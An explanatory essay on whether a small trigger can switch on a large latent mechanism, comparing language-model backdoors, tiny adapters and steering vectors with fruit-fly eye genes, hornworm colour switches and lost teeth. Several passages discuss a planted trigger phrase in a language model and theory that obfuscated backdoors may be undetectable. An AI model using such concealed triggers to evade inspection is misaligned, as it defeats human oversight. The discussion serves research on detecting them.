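# Can a small trigger switch on a large learned mechanism in a neural network?

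## What the question is and how to measure a trigger

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Language models, the networks that produce text, have billions of weights, yet a very small change can sometimes alter what a whole model does. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a model with eight billion weights that switches from English to French when its input ends with three particular Latin words. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training only thirteen numbers (26 bytes) raised the score of a model with more than seven billion weights from 76% to 91% on a standard set of school maths problems. Three Latin words don't contain French grammar, and 26 bytes are too few to teach arithmetic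 from scratch, so both models must rely mostly on mechanisms they already had.

A trigger is a small change that sets off a much larger process, and the mechanism is the machinery that carries out that process. A mechanism is latent if it is present in the system but does not show under ordinary conditions. In biology, one gene or one hormone can start the growth of a whole organ. Small triggers are known to exist, but it is an open question whether evolution or training would ever leave a large mechanism unused until a trigger activated it. If so, an AI system could suddenly gain a new ability from a change too small for anyone to notice.

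### How a network gets its mechanisms

The mechanisms inside a language model come from gradient descent rather than from a programmer. This procedure measures the model's error on some examples and computes the gradient, which lists how quickly the error would rise or fall as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards.

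One form of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These checks provide little information. Morris and colleagues point out that if each check returns only pass or fail, *k* attempts at a problem supply at most *k* bits about how to do the task. A worked solution that the model must imitate word for word supplies many more bits, though most of them are about phrasing.

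Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, usually LoRA, leaves the model's original weights frozen. The adapter adds the product of two thin tables to each large table of weights, and training changes only the thin tables. *Tina* (2025), a project on small reasoning models, notes that a developer can use such an adapter to switch reasoning behaviour on and off without keeping several full copies of the model. For one seven-billion-weight model, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives a range of 2.5 million to 81 million trained numbers for ordinary LoRA, and more restrictive designs have as few as one trained number.

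As a network processes its input, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, the network's internal activity. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that an experimenter adds to those numbers, without changing the weights or the text.

A trigger can act through a network's input, its internal activity or its weights. Anyone who can type to a model can supply a phrase, which has an effect only while it stays in the context. Steering the internal activity requires access to the running network. A change to the weights affects every later input, but it is harder to interpret because the change may itself contain the new mechanism, a problem that a phrase mostly avoids. An adapter with 81 million parameters has plenty of room for one, while an adapter with thirteen has almost none. The main reason to measure a trigger's size is that it gives evidence about whether the mechanism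 was already in the network or came with the trigger.

### Shared and dormant mechanisms

A latent mechanism may be shared, meaning that it consists of parts the system regularly uses for something else. For example, a model trained on French text runs its machinery for writing French whenever it receives French text, and the Latin phrase redirects the output towards that machinery. The parts can be in regular use even when the combination is new. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which describes a way of searching for steering vectors and adapters without specifying the behaviour in advance, reports an adapter that produced mathematical reasoning in Portuguese after training on one arithmetic prompt. Few people would have asked the model for that combination, but both skills are useful in pretraining.

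A dormant mechanism is one whose parts are not in use for anything. An imaginary example is a block of weights that could play strong chess but affected no output during training. From outside, a dormant mechanism looks the same as one whose parts are shared with other behaviour, since in both cases an ability appears that nobody had seen. Researchers can distinguish them by damaging the mechanism and checking whether the model gets worse at other things. If ordinary behaviour suffers, the parts were shared. Finding no harm is weaker evidence for dormancy, because no set of tests covers everything a model does.

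Backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained into a model to appear only with a chosen trigger, need separate handling. The developers of the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied planted the Latin phrase during pretraining, so the switch to French ran, and gradient descent improved it, long before anyone tested it. Such a model proves that a network can contain a very selective gate, meaning whatever part determines whether a mechanism runs, but it is no evidence that training would produce one unless someone trained for it.

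### Effective key size

The effective key size of a trigger is the number of bits needed to hit a working one by chance. If *p* is the share of possible triggers that work, then

effective key size = −log₂(*p*).

A mechanism that half of all triggers set off has a key of one bit, and each further bit halves the share again.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁹, or about 2 × 10⁴², possible sequences of nine tokens, the length of the Latin phrase. If exactly one works, the key size is 9 × log₂(50,000), or about 140 bits. If a million different phrases work equally well, the share *p* is a million times larger, and the key size falls by log₂ of a million, about 20 bits, to about 120 bits. Kulumba and colleagues found that the Latin phrase also works with its three words reordered. Five of the six possible orders work at least 96% of the time, and the sixth works about 70% of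 the time. Counting all six as working keys reduces the key size by only 2.6 bits.

The formula is older than its use on neural networks. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, use the same expression for the share of a system's possible configurations that perform a function to a given degree, and apply it to RNA molecules, simulated organisms and strings of letters. In their simplest example, someone has ten letters with which to call the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would MAPLENMAIN. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would bring a quick response, which works out at 37 bits. The number of bits depends on how good a response is required. A vaguer call such as BURNINGNOW is less likely to succeed, and if that lower chance is enough,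 more strings count and the key gets smaller.

The size of a trigger's key depends just as much on what counts as a possible trigger and how likely each one is, so a figure such as 140 bits is incomplete without that baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power*, an AI theory essay, uses the same logarithm of a fraction to measure how small a target an intelligent process hits, and its measure is relative to a prior distribution over outcomes. If one in a million of the prompts people actually type contains a working phrase, the key is 20 bits relative to ordinary use, even if it would be 140 bits relative to random strings of tokens.

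The exact number also can't be determined for most real systems. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* explains that, for the biological version, one would have to know how every possible configuration performs, including those nobody has tried. Usually one can only set bounds on the number.

### Why a short trigger can be hard to find

The nine-token trigger is easy to write down once known, but finding it by chance would mean searching about 10⁴² sequences, which would take about 10²⁵ years at a billion tries a second. Its written length of 140 bits is an upper limit on the key size, since at least one string of that length works. However, a limit that high doesn't show that a random search is feasible.

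Short triggers seem to be common, at least for small effects. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that prompts of ten tokens or fewer could make a model predict the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage over 97% of the time, and that prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. These tests measured a single output token, so they show how short a trigger can be but provide little evidence about how large a mechanism it can switch on.

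Random trials measure *p* poorly when it is small. If a million attempts all fail, *p* is probably below three in a million, which means the key is probably longer than about 18 bits. But those failures cannot show whether the key is 40 bits or 140 bits long, or whether the model has the mechanism at all. The writer Gwern told users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

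In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran four billion random inputs through each of several very small models (one to four layers) to measure how often particular tokens were the top output. They then picked tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion (equivalent to keys of 17 to 30 bits) and tested how well several methods could estimate those frequencies from only 65,536 runs of the model. The most accurate methods sampled more heavily from inputs that favoured the target token, then corrected for that bias. These methods still have to find an input that produces the token. Fitting a curve to the model's internal activity or output scores and extrapolating to the rare event does not require this, but it was less accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers the same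 range of probabilities, which stops far short of a 120-bit key. Its method splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones, each a little closer to the target.

If a nearly right trigger produces a nearly right response, a search can improve its guess step by step, and the key size greatly overstates the difficulty of finding the trigger. For example, the adapter of Morris and colleagues has thirteen numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Yet a training run reached a good setting with roughly 90,000 graded attempts at problems, because the gradient provided a direction for improvement at each step. The Latin phrase behaves much more like a password. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled its nine tokens, the parts of the network that normally assemble the trigger had almost no effect.

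Theoretical work suggests that even a clever search can fail to find a trigger of the password kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies an attacker who must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. Defence is impossible for a defender with limited computing power if the class of functions is rich enough to support obfuscation, which roughly means hiding a program's workings from anyone who inspects it. This result concerns deliberate concealment and doesn't settle whether ordinary training ever produces such a hard-to-find trigger by accident.

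### The two arguments

The case for powerful small triggers starts from how little information it takes to select a behaviour. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes 20 bits, however complicated the behaviour is, because the complication lies in the mechanism. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) made an early version of this argument about GPT-3. It proposed that solved examples in a prompt mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned, whereas the usual view at the time was that they taught it the task. Its test was French-to-English translation. On a 13-billion-weight model, a bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3, against 27.9 for a standard prompt with ten examples. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6. This is a single task, and examples could still help, since a prompt with 64 of them scored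 38.3. But ten sentences are too few to teach anyone French, so the knowledge must have been in the weights.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument measurable. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then measures how much shorter that program can be when it has access to a trained model. The program can contain a prompt, some training data or an adapter, all counted in bits. On GSM8K, the school maths test that Morris and colleagues also used, the three pretrained models started with scores between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In a control test with a smaller model, the best score from any program was 67.6% after pretraining but 1.1% when the weights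 were still random, so the same methods achieve almost nothing without a learned mechanism to work on.

These program lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. They also leave out the effort of finding the program. One of the models, however, needed about six gigabytes of program before its score on the same test stopped rising, and a program that large may well be teaching the model something new.

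The case against is that training could not build a mechanism that never affects the output. Gradient descent changes a weight according to its effect on the error. Changing the weights of such a mechanism leaves the error the same, so the gradient through the closed gate is zero and nothing pushes the parts towards working together. Chance would not build a large mechanism either, because only a minute share of random weight settings form one that works. By the measure of Hazen and colleagues, a large mechanism therefore has high functional information, which only a process that repeatedly tries the mechanism out can supply. Even if the mechanism did form, later training might reuse its idle weights for other purposes without raising the error, so nothing would signal the loss. Similarly, natural selection acts on the traits an organism shows, so a mutation that wrecks a permanently silent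 gene does not harm its bearer and can spread.

These two arguments conflict only when the mechanism is dormant. The first is about how much information it takes to select an existing mechanism, and the second is about how mechanisms form and are maintained. Both can be right about a shared mechanism, because other uses build and maintain it and a few bits redirect it. For a dormant mechanism, the case against looks much stronger, because needing few bits to select a mechanism doesn't explain where it came from. But that case doesn't cover a dormant mechanism that may once have been in full use. Its past use would explain its origin, and whether a trigger could still switch it on would depend on how fast it decays.

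## One gene that starts the growth of an eye

The fruit fly gene *eyeless* is a small trigger for a large mechanism in regular use. Biologists first described it in 1915, through a mutation that shrinks or removes a fly's compound eyes. The mutation shows that the eyes need the gene, but not that the gene is a switch, because breaking any essential part would have the same result. To test for a switch, an experimenter has to turn the gene on where it is normally off. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995) did this in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, and eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae.

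### How the experiment worked

*Eyeless* encodes a transcription factor, a protein that attaches to DNA near other genes and makes them more or less active. In a normal larva, the gene is on in parts of the nervous system and in the tissue that will become the eyes. A fly's wings, legs, antennae and eyes grow from imaginal discs, small sacs of cells inside the larva. Each wing and leg has its own disc, while an eye and an antenna grow from two parts of the same disc.

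Halder and colleagues crossed two stocks of flies to turn on *eyeless* in the wrong places. One stock, the driver, made a yeast protein called GAL4 only in certain tissues. The other carried an extra copy of *eyeless* behind a stretch of DNA that GAL4 attaches to. Flies have no GAL4 of their own, so the extra copy does nothing until the two stocks are crossed. In the offspring, it turns on wherever the driver makes GAL4, so the choice of driver determines where the trigger acts.

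Crosses with only three of about 20 drivers produced living adults. The other crosses killed the flies, probably because those drivers switched the gene on in various tissues of the embryo. Even with the driver the experimenters studied most closely, nearly all the adults were female. Most males died as larvae, probably because they made twice as much GAL4.

At 25°C, a temperature at which GAL4 works well, all the offspring from this driver had extra eye tissue. It grew on the wings, all six legs, the antennae and the halteres (small balancing organs behind the wings). Another driver gave every fly eye facets on both wings. The remaining driver was weakly active in a small spot on the wing and produced only red eye pigment, also in every fly. A weak trigger seems to start only part of the process.

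One extra eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal eye. In sections of extra eyes on the antennae, Halder and colleagues found the full set of cell types, with the light-sensing cells in their normal arrangement. These cells also seemed to form in the usual order, first singly and then in groups of three, five, seven and eight. Some facets had fused, and some of the bristles between them were irregularly spaced. The eyes on the legs were smaller, and the wing with the 350-facet eye had lost much of its own structure. It was unknown whether the extra eyes could see or whether their nerve fibres reached the right parts of the brain, although early evidence suggested that their cells responded electrically to light.

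The experimenters then used the same driver to turn on Pax6, the mouse counterpart of *eyeless*. Insects and mammals have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, but the two proteins are still 94% identical in one of the regions that attach to DNA and 90% identical in the other. The flies again grew fly-eye facets on their legs. A mouse eye has one lens and no facets, so the mouse gene can't have supplied the design of a compound eye. The design must have come from the fly's own genome, much as the French grammar came from the language model, not the Latin phrase.

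Not every animal's version of the gene can stand in for the fly's. *Cloning and Functional Analysis of Pax6 from the Hydrothermal Vent Tubeworm* reports that a tubeworm's Pax6 killed flies early in life with all four drivers tested.

### From one protein to thousands of genes

The Eyeless protein starts a cascade by turning on genes whose proteins turn on further genes. *Analysis of the Transcriptomes Downstream of Eyeless* (Nfonsam, Cano and colleagues, 2012) lists five genes that Eyeless probably acts on directly. Four of them, *eyes absent*, *sine oculis*, *optix* and *atonal*, encode transcription factors, like *eyeless* itself.

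The proteins made by *eyes absent* and *sine oculis* probably act directly on several more genes. These include *dachshund*, which encodes another transcription factor; *string*, which regulates cell division; and *hedgehog*, whose protein carries signals between cells. The two proteins also regulate *eyeless* and *sine oculis* itself. Such feedback links *eyeless*, *eyes absent*, *sine oculis* and *dachshund* into a network whose members regulate each other, and it may help keep the process going once it has started.

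Signals between cells then organise the tissue. A groove called the morphogenetic furrow moves across the disc. Cells ahead of it divide, while those behind it turn into specialised parts of the eye. Genes for working components, such as rhodopsin, which absorbs light, become active late in the process. Halder and colleagues suspected that Eyeless acts on some of these later steps as well as the early ones. Much of the middle of the cascade was still unknown in 2012, when Nfonsam and colleagues called it "a black box."

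Halder and colleagues estimated that growing a fly's eye involves more than 2,500 genes. About 15% of reporter genes inserted at random places in the genome became active in the developing eye, and they assumed that a fly has at least 17,000 genes. That gene count now looks too high. Nfonsam and colleagues detected 11,218 active genes in the disc that forms the eye and antenna, which they report as 84% of all known fly genes. This implies a total of about 13,400 genes, and 15% of that would be about 2,000.

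Few of these genes can be used only in eyes. Nfonsam and colleagues detected 12,048 active genes in ordinary wing discs. There are only about 13,400 genes in total, so at least 9,900 must have been active in both kinds of disc. Their threshold for detection was low (a single matching fragment of RNA was enough), so some of these genes may have been barely active. Still, a wing cell already uses most of these genes, and *eyeless* mainly changes which ones are strongly active together. The complete eye mechanism also runs in the fly's head, so in this report's terms it is a shared mechanism that is latent only in the wing.

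### Where the trigger fails

*Eyeless* does not turn every cell that receives it into eye tissue. In *The morphogen Decapentaplegic employs a two-tier mechanism*, Aggarwal, Gera and colleagues (2016) compared two drivers, which turned on *eyeless* in different parts of the wing disc. Cells along the boundary between the front and back of this disc make Decapentaplegic (Dpp), a protein that signals to other cells. One driver turned on *eyeless* along that boundary, and light-sensing cells formed all the way along it. The other turned it on across the whole upper side of the future wing, but light-sensing cells formed only in a patch near the boundary.

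Nfonsam and colleagues supplied the missing signals. With a driver active across the same side of the wing, *eyeless* alone converted about 15% of the disc's surface into developing eye. Adding Dpp, Hedgehog or an active form of Notch, another signalling protein, raised this to 30–40%. None of these signals produced light-sensing cells without *eyeless*. The gate therefore behaves roughly like a logical AND of Eyeless and suitable signals from the cell's surroundings.

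In wing cells, the gate also includes Polycomb proteins, which keep the eye genes silent by changing how the cell packs its DNA. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Dpp helps to activate the eye genes and also, through a separate pathway, lowers the amount of Polycomb protein. When they weakened the separate pathway, the levels of two key eye proteins fell by 30–40% and far fewer light-sensing cells formed. Directly reducing Polycomb reversed much of this loss. The pathway made no difference to normal eyes, so it seems to matter only when a cell has to switch from another fate.

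*Identification of Retinal Transformation Hot Spots in Developing Drosophila Epithelia* reports a much larger screen, in which 89 of 5,037 combinations of eye genes and drivers (1.8%) produced adults with extra compound eyes. The gate is therefore selective, with an effective key size of just under six bits. Some of the other combinations killed the flies before it was clear whether an eye would form, so the true success rate may be higher and the key a little shorter.

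This figure doesn't count the search for the right genes, because the experimenters chose genes already known to build eyes. At least five single genes can start an extra eye: *eyeless*, its close relative *twin of eyeless*, *eyes absent*, *dachshund* and *teashirt*. Picking any one of these five from 13,400 genes takes about 11 bits. Adding the six bits for the driver gives roughly 17 bits for a random gene in a random place. This number is rough because the screen included combinations of genes, but it is still very small compared with the information needed to specify an eye.

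### What became of the "master control gene"

Halder and colleagues called *eyeless* "the master control gene" for building an eye, placed it at the top of the hierarchy and suggested that it might have this role throughout the animal kingdom. Later work has upheld the experiment's result but weakened the case for that label. *Targeted expression of teashirt induces ectopic eyes in Drosophila* reports that *teashirt* and *eyeless* turn each other on, which is hard to fit into a hierarchy with one gene at the top. The gene also does not start the process unprompted. In *Conservation of Pax 6 function and upstream activation by Notch signaling* (2002), Onuma, Takahashi and colleagues, including Gehring, place Notch upstream of Pax6 in the eye development of both frogs and flies.

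The claim about the whole animal kingdom has held up less well. *Deep Diversity* (Vöcking, Macias-Muñoz and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among jellyfish and their relatives, one species seems to use the gene *paxB* for its eyes and another uses *paxA*. Eyes may have evolved independently 40 to 60 times or more. If so, some similarities between distantly related animals could have arisen because separate lineages recruited the same old regulatory genes for a new organ, rather than because they all inherited one programme for building eyes.

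Biologists still use the term "master regulator", but in a more modest sense. Shaw, Barr and Üren (2024), in *The PAX Genes*, define it as a gene that is highly active in its tissue, reinforces its own activity, attaches to the control regions of that tissue's genes, and promotes the genes for one kind of cell while holding back those for others. Several genes in one network can meet this description. The gene that triggers eye growth also has regular functions elsewhere. The review lists roles for PAX6 in the brain and in hormone-producing cells of the gut. Flies that lack *eyeless* completely die, and the loss of their eyes is not what kills them, so they need the gene outside the eye too.

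### How selection can build a switch

The switch in the fly experiments evolved long ago, but *Evolution of a Polyphenism by Genetic Accommodation* (Suzuki and Nijhout, 2006) describes one that evolved in the laboratory. A polyphenism is a set of distinct forms that the same genome can produce in different environments. For example, caterpillars of the hornworm *Manduca quinquemaculata* are black when they grow up at 20°C and green at 28°C. The related tobacco hornworm, *Manduca sexta*, is normally green at any temperature, but it has a mutant strain that is normally black. Suzuki and Nijhout set out to breed a temperature switch into the black strain.

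*Evolution of a polyphenism*, a biologist's commentary on the experiment, describes how the experimenters exposed 300 black caterpillars to 42°C for six hours. This heat shock had no visible effect on normal green caterpillars, but the black ones turned every shade from black to green. The experimenters scored their color from 0 (black) to 4 (green), then bred the greenest together to start one line and the blackest together to start another. They chose the parents at random in a control line, which also received the heat shock in every generation.

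The line bred for blackness stopped responding to heat after about the seventh generation. By the thirteenth, the line bred for greenness turned almost completely green after a heat shock. It had also become sensitive to ordinary warmth. When thirteenth-generation caterpillars were reared at constant temperatures, this line changed from mostly black to mostly green around a midpoint of 28.5°C. Phillips, in the news report *Unleashing genetic diversity*, says the switch took ten generations of selection rather than thirteen.

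The explanation is juvenile hormone, which suppresses black pigment. In Suzuki and Nijhout's model, a caterpillar is black if its hormone level stays below a lower threshold, green if the level is above an upper threshold, and an intermediate colour if it is between the two. Normal tobacco hornworms have enough of the hormone to be above the upper threshold at every temperature, so inherited differences in how strongly heat raises the hormone don't affect their colour. The black mutation lowers the hormone to just below the thresholds, where the same differences determine whether a heated caterpillar changes colour. Selection could then strengthen the response to heat in one line and remove it in the other.

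Later studies support this account. Suzuki and Nijhout crossed the two selected lines and traced the switch to one gene with a large effect and many with smaller effects (*Genetic basis of adaptive evolution of a polyphenism by genetic accommodation*, 2008). Suzuki, Amaya and colleagues found that hormone signalling depended on temperature in the switching line and stayed low at all temperatures in the black one (*Molecular mechanisms underlying the evolution of a color polyphenism by genetic accommodation*, 2025). Wade Hazel, a biologist outside the project, told Phillips he found the demonstration convincing but wanted to know whether the wild species with a natural switch shows the same hormonal changes.

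Thirteen generations would be far too few to evolve a hormone system or a set of pigment enzymes, but the caterpillars already had both, and the species already used them. Selection only had to adjust the gate, which it could do by combining gene variants present in the 300 founders.

### Why both settings have to matter

A switch is useful only if each setting is better in some circumstances. Suzuki told Phillips that black probably helps a hornworm caterpillar absorb heat, while green hides it among leaves. In the fly, the circumstances vary across the body, since nearly every cell carries the same genes but only some cells should build an eye. A fly with a mutation that damages the eye mechanism has poor eyes. If a mutation leaves the gate open instead, it ruins a wing or kills the fly. Selection removes both kinds of mutation in every generation, so it maintains both the mechanism and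 the gate.

Selection can preserve the green form even if it is used only in some seasons, though the effect is weaker. Suppose hot weather comes in one generation out of ten, and a mutation that spoils the green form reduces survival by 10% in those generations. On average, the mutation reduces survival by about 1%, and selection in a large population can still remove it. If hot weather never came, the mutation would not affect survival, and selection would not protect the green form from decay.

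The hornworm experiment covers only half of this argument, because the experimenters selected on colour after heat shock. By the commentary's account, they did not select for caterpillars that stayed black in the cool, so a line that was green at all temperatures would also have met their standard. Nijhout's *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes* recounts an older experiment with similarly one-sided selection. In the 1950s, C. H. Waddington heated fly pupae to 40°C for four hours and bred from the adults that lacked certain small veins in their wings. After about 14 generations, some flies lacked the veins without any heat, and further selection made the trait permanent. Heat was no longer needed as a trigger because nothing in the breeding scheme had favoured normal wings in unheated flies.

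Pretraining on mixed text tests both settings in a similar way. A model predicts French text badly if its mechanism for French is damaged, and English text badly if its French leaks into English. Gradient descent corrects both errors, so it would be unsurprising for it to produce a selective gate on a large mechanism, provided that the training text includes both languages.

Biology also offers an example of what builds up when selection can't act on it. Nijhout describes a protein called Hsp90, which attaches to faulty versions of other proteins and blocks their effects, so mutations can accumulate without changing the animal. When Rutherford and Lindquist disabled Hsp90 in flies in 1998, the hidden mutations produced a wide assortment of defects all at once. In a few cases, they selectively bred flies with a defect until it partly persisted with Hsp90 working normally. But the hidden mutations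 had not combined to produce anything like the eye on the fly's wing, with its full set of cell types in their proper arrangement.

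## Lost teeth in birds and fish

An unused developmental programme decays without selection to protect it, but it may stay recoverable for a long time. Teeth are a good test of how long, because several groups of animals lost some or all of theirs tens of millions of years ago, and experimenters have tried to bring them back.

The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo wrote in 1893 that an organism never returns exactly to a former state, even if its old conditions of life return. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* (Forni, Fusco and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves room for a lost organ to come back in an altered form. Today, "Dollo's law" usually means the stronger claim that a complex structure, once lost, does not come back at all, because mutations ruin the genes for it.

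### How long an unused gene lasts

*Dollo's law and the death and resurrection of genes* (Marshall, Raff and Raff, 1994) estimates how long a silenced gene can still be reactivated, using data on how quickly genes lose their coding information, for proteins that tolerate different amounts of change. It concludes that a silenced gene has a significant chance of reactivation over 0.5 to 6 million years, but not after about 10 million. *Molecular Tooth Decay* (DeSalle, 2009) notes that the estimate is for genes of up to 2,000 DNA letters and has a wide margin of error. The estimate also assumes that selection neither removes nor favours mutations in the silenced gene.

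A simplified version of the calculation shows why length matters. If disabling mutations occur at a constant rate *r* per letter per million years, the chance that a stretch of *L* letters is still intact after *t* million years is

e^(−*rLt*).

DeSalle reports a probability of 0.014 that the gene for enamelin, a protein needed for tooth enamel, would recover its function after 10 million years. Under the simple formula, that is a half-life of about 1.6 million years. If a structure needed two such genes, the chance that both were still usable would be 0.014², or about one in 5,100. A mechanism that depends on many unused genes therefore becomes unrecoverable much sooner than a typical one of those genes does.

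A stretch of DNA one-twentieth as long would have a half-life of about 32 million years. This fits the simulations that Forni and colleagues cite, in which the chance of restoring a long gene falls sharply after about one million years, while elements shorter than 100 letters remain restorable for tens of millions. Transcription factors attach to many of these short elements, so parts of a gene's switch can outlast the gene.

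Other estimates are longer. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (Jackman, Lynch and Gibert, 2025) reports that Collin and Miglietta estimated about 8 million years, with an upper limit of 16 to 24 million, from the rate at which spare gene copies disappear after an entire genome duplicates. All these figures apply only to genes with a single function, and most vertebrate genes have several. For example, *dlx2*, which helps make teeth, is also active in the nervous and respiratory systems of mammals. An animal that loses its teeth still needs *dlx2*, so selection continues to remove harmful mutations from it.

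### Teeth in chicken embryos

Meredith, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for a single loss of mineralized teeth in the common avian ancestor*, estimate that the ancestors of modern birds lost their tooth enamel about 116 million years ago. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Conservation of early odontogenic signaling pathways in Aves*, found that chick embryos still form a rudiment resembling an early stage of a mammal's molar, although by any of the estimates above, a tooth programme unused for that long should be beyond recovery. Four genes that mark the tooth-forming region in mice are active there, but three others that help to start a tooth (*Bmp4*, *Msx1* and *Msx2*) are not.

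*The development of archosaurian first-generation teeth in a chicken mutant* (Harris, Hasso and colleagues, 2006) describes chicken embryos with the *talpid2* mutation that grew teeth resembling the first teeth of an alligator embryo. The mutation affects several parts of the body and causes extra toes and a malformed face. The researchers also reproduced the early steps of tooth development in normal chick embryos by activating beta-catenin, a signalling protein. Scientific American reports that normal embryos treated with an engineered virus grew teeth briefly, then reabsorbed them into the beak.

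Harris and colleagues explain the result by the relative position of two tissues. A tooth starts to form when signals from the lining of the mouth reach underlying tissue that can respond to them. In a normal bird, the source of the signals no longer lies over that tissue. The mutation shifts the boundary of the mouth lining and brings the two together again. Like *eyeless* in a fly's wing, the mutation supplies a signal to tissue that does not usually receive it.

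The chicken's teeth were less complete than the fly's extra eyes. According to the 2025 review by Jackman and colleagues, they contained the soft precursor of dentin, the hard material that forms most of a tooth, but no true dentin or enamel. The embryos died before hatching, so nobody has seen such teeth in an adult chicken.

### Why the enamel did not return

Birds can't make enamel because they no longer have working genes for it. Meredith and colleagues searched the genomes of 48 bird species, from nearly every living order, for six genes that work mainly in teeth. One is needed for dentin and five for enamel. All six were broken in every species. Across the 48 species, the researchers found more than 1,300 separate deletions and frameshifts, which change how the rest of a gene is read. In five of the six genes, all 48 species shared some of the same disabling mutations, so those mutations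 must have arisen before the species' last common ancestor.

Hundreds of other genes help make a tooth, and most have essential functions elsewhere. Forni and colleagues suggest that the early signalling steps persisted in birds because feathers and scales use similar ones. Birds therefore lost some parts of the tooth programme and kept others. A mutation can still start a tooth, but no signal can make a bird produce enamel, because its enamel genes no longer work.

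Among mammals, armadillos, sloths and aardvarks have teeth without enamel. Meredith and colleagues found that all three still have a working dentin gene. All five enamel genes are broken in the sloth and the aardvark, and at least three are broken in the armadillo. The Chinese pangolin, which has no teeth, has also lost the coding parts of the dentin gene. This is good evidence that a gene lasts as long as the animal still uses its product. Some evidence suggests that the six genes are also active outside teeth, but that activity evidently wasn't enough to preserve them in birds.

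DeSalle's account of the enamelin gene in mammals suggests that, at least for this gene, the loss of enamel led to the genetic damage rather than the other way round. Some lineages had already lost their enamel while the gene still had no obvious damage. Biologists measure selection on a gene by comparing mutations that change its protein with mutations that don't. The ratio is about 1 when selection has no effect, and lower when selection removes harmful changes. It was 0.51 in lineages with enamel, 0.83 in those that had lost enamel but not yet the gene, and 1.02 once the gene was broken. Enamel did not return in any lineage after the gene had decayed.

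### Teeth in the mouths of zebrafish

Zebrafish have teeth only in the throat. Their ancestors lost their mouth teeth 50 to 100 million years ago, or possibly as many as 250 million. In *Blocking endogenous retinoic acid degradation induces oral tooth formation in zebrafish*, Jackman, Miranda Portillo and colleagues (2024) tried to restore the mouth teeth with talarozole, a drug that blocks the enzymes that break down retinoic acid. Fish embryos need this signalling molecule to start their throat teeth.

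The experimenters began the treatment 24 hours after fertilisation. Tooth germs (the buds from which teeth grow) then appeared around the mouth, and two genes that mark developing teeth were active in them. By 128 hours, some of the germs had begun to calcify, though less than normal. At 150 hours there was no sign of further calcification, and none of the germs had become a working tooth. The germs in both the mouth and the throat seemed to have stopped growing or started to degenerate.

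The drug also caused swelling around the heart, small fins, a curved body and malformed jaws. The mouth opened too far back, so the new tooth germs might have been misplaced throat teeth. But the mouth still had tooth germs after it later moved forward, which makes that explanation less likely.

Other researchers had earlier tried a different trigger, according to the 2025 review. They increased the activity of the gene *Ectodysplasin* in zebrafish, which restored upper teeth in the throat but none in the mouth, and concluded that mouth teeth would need several genetic changes. The review argues that retinoic acid acts earlier in the cascade, so this one signal can turn on several later ones. The failure of one trigger was therefore poor evidence that the mechanism for making mouth teeth was gone.

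An earlier experiment had suggested that some of the relevant DNA survived. When experimenters put a control element of the zebrafish gene *dlx2b* into the Mexican tetra, a fish with mouth teeth, it turned on a marker gene in those teeth. The review presents this as evidence that the element kept its function for roughly 50 million years. But *dlx2b* is also active in the throat teeth that zebrafish still grow, so the element may have been in use the whole time.

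### The frog that regained its lower teeth

One frog species seems to have regained lost teeth naturally. Guenther's marsupial frog, *Gastrotheca guentheri*, is the only known frog with true teeth in its lower jaw. Using an evolutionary tree of 170 amphibian species, the biologist John Wiens inferred that the ancestors of modern frogs lost these teeth at least 230 million years ago and that this species regained them within the last 5 to 17 million years. Unlike the chickens and zebrafish, this frog has the teeth as a healthy adult.

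Many frogs kept their upper teeth throughout that time. Paluh, Brinkman and colleagues (2025), in *The metamorphic transition of the frog mouth*, looked for traces of a tooth programme in both jaws of the Cuban tree frog, which has only upper teeth. In the upper jaw, they found the same early pattern of gene activity as in other toothed vertebrates. They found no sign that a tooth had begun to form in the lower jaw of any of 45 specimens. If other frogs are similar, the lower teeth of *G. guentheri* probably arose when the programme still in use in the upper jaw became active in the lower one, rather than through the completion of half-built lower teeth that its ancestors had kept making.

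### Reuse as the explanation

The 2025 review by Jackman and colleagues proposes that a lost structure can return only if the animal still builds a related one. It separates the programme for building a tooth from the signals that determine where teeth grow. If those signals change and only some of the teeth disappear, selection maintains the programme because the animal still needs it for the rest. The lost teeth can then return if the signals do. If every tooth disappears, the programme decays, and later signals cannot restore the teeth. By this account, the lost teeth that can return are latent, but they depend on a mechanism shared with the remaining teeth.

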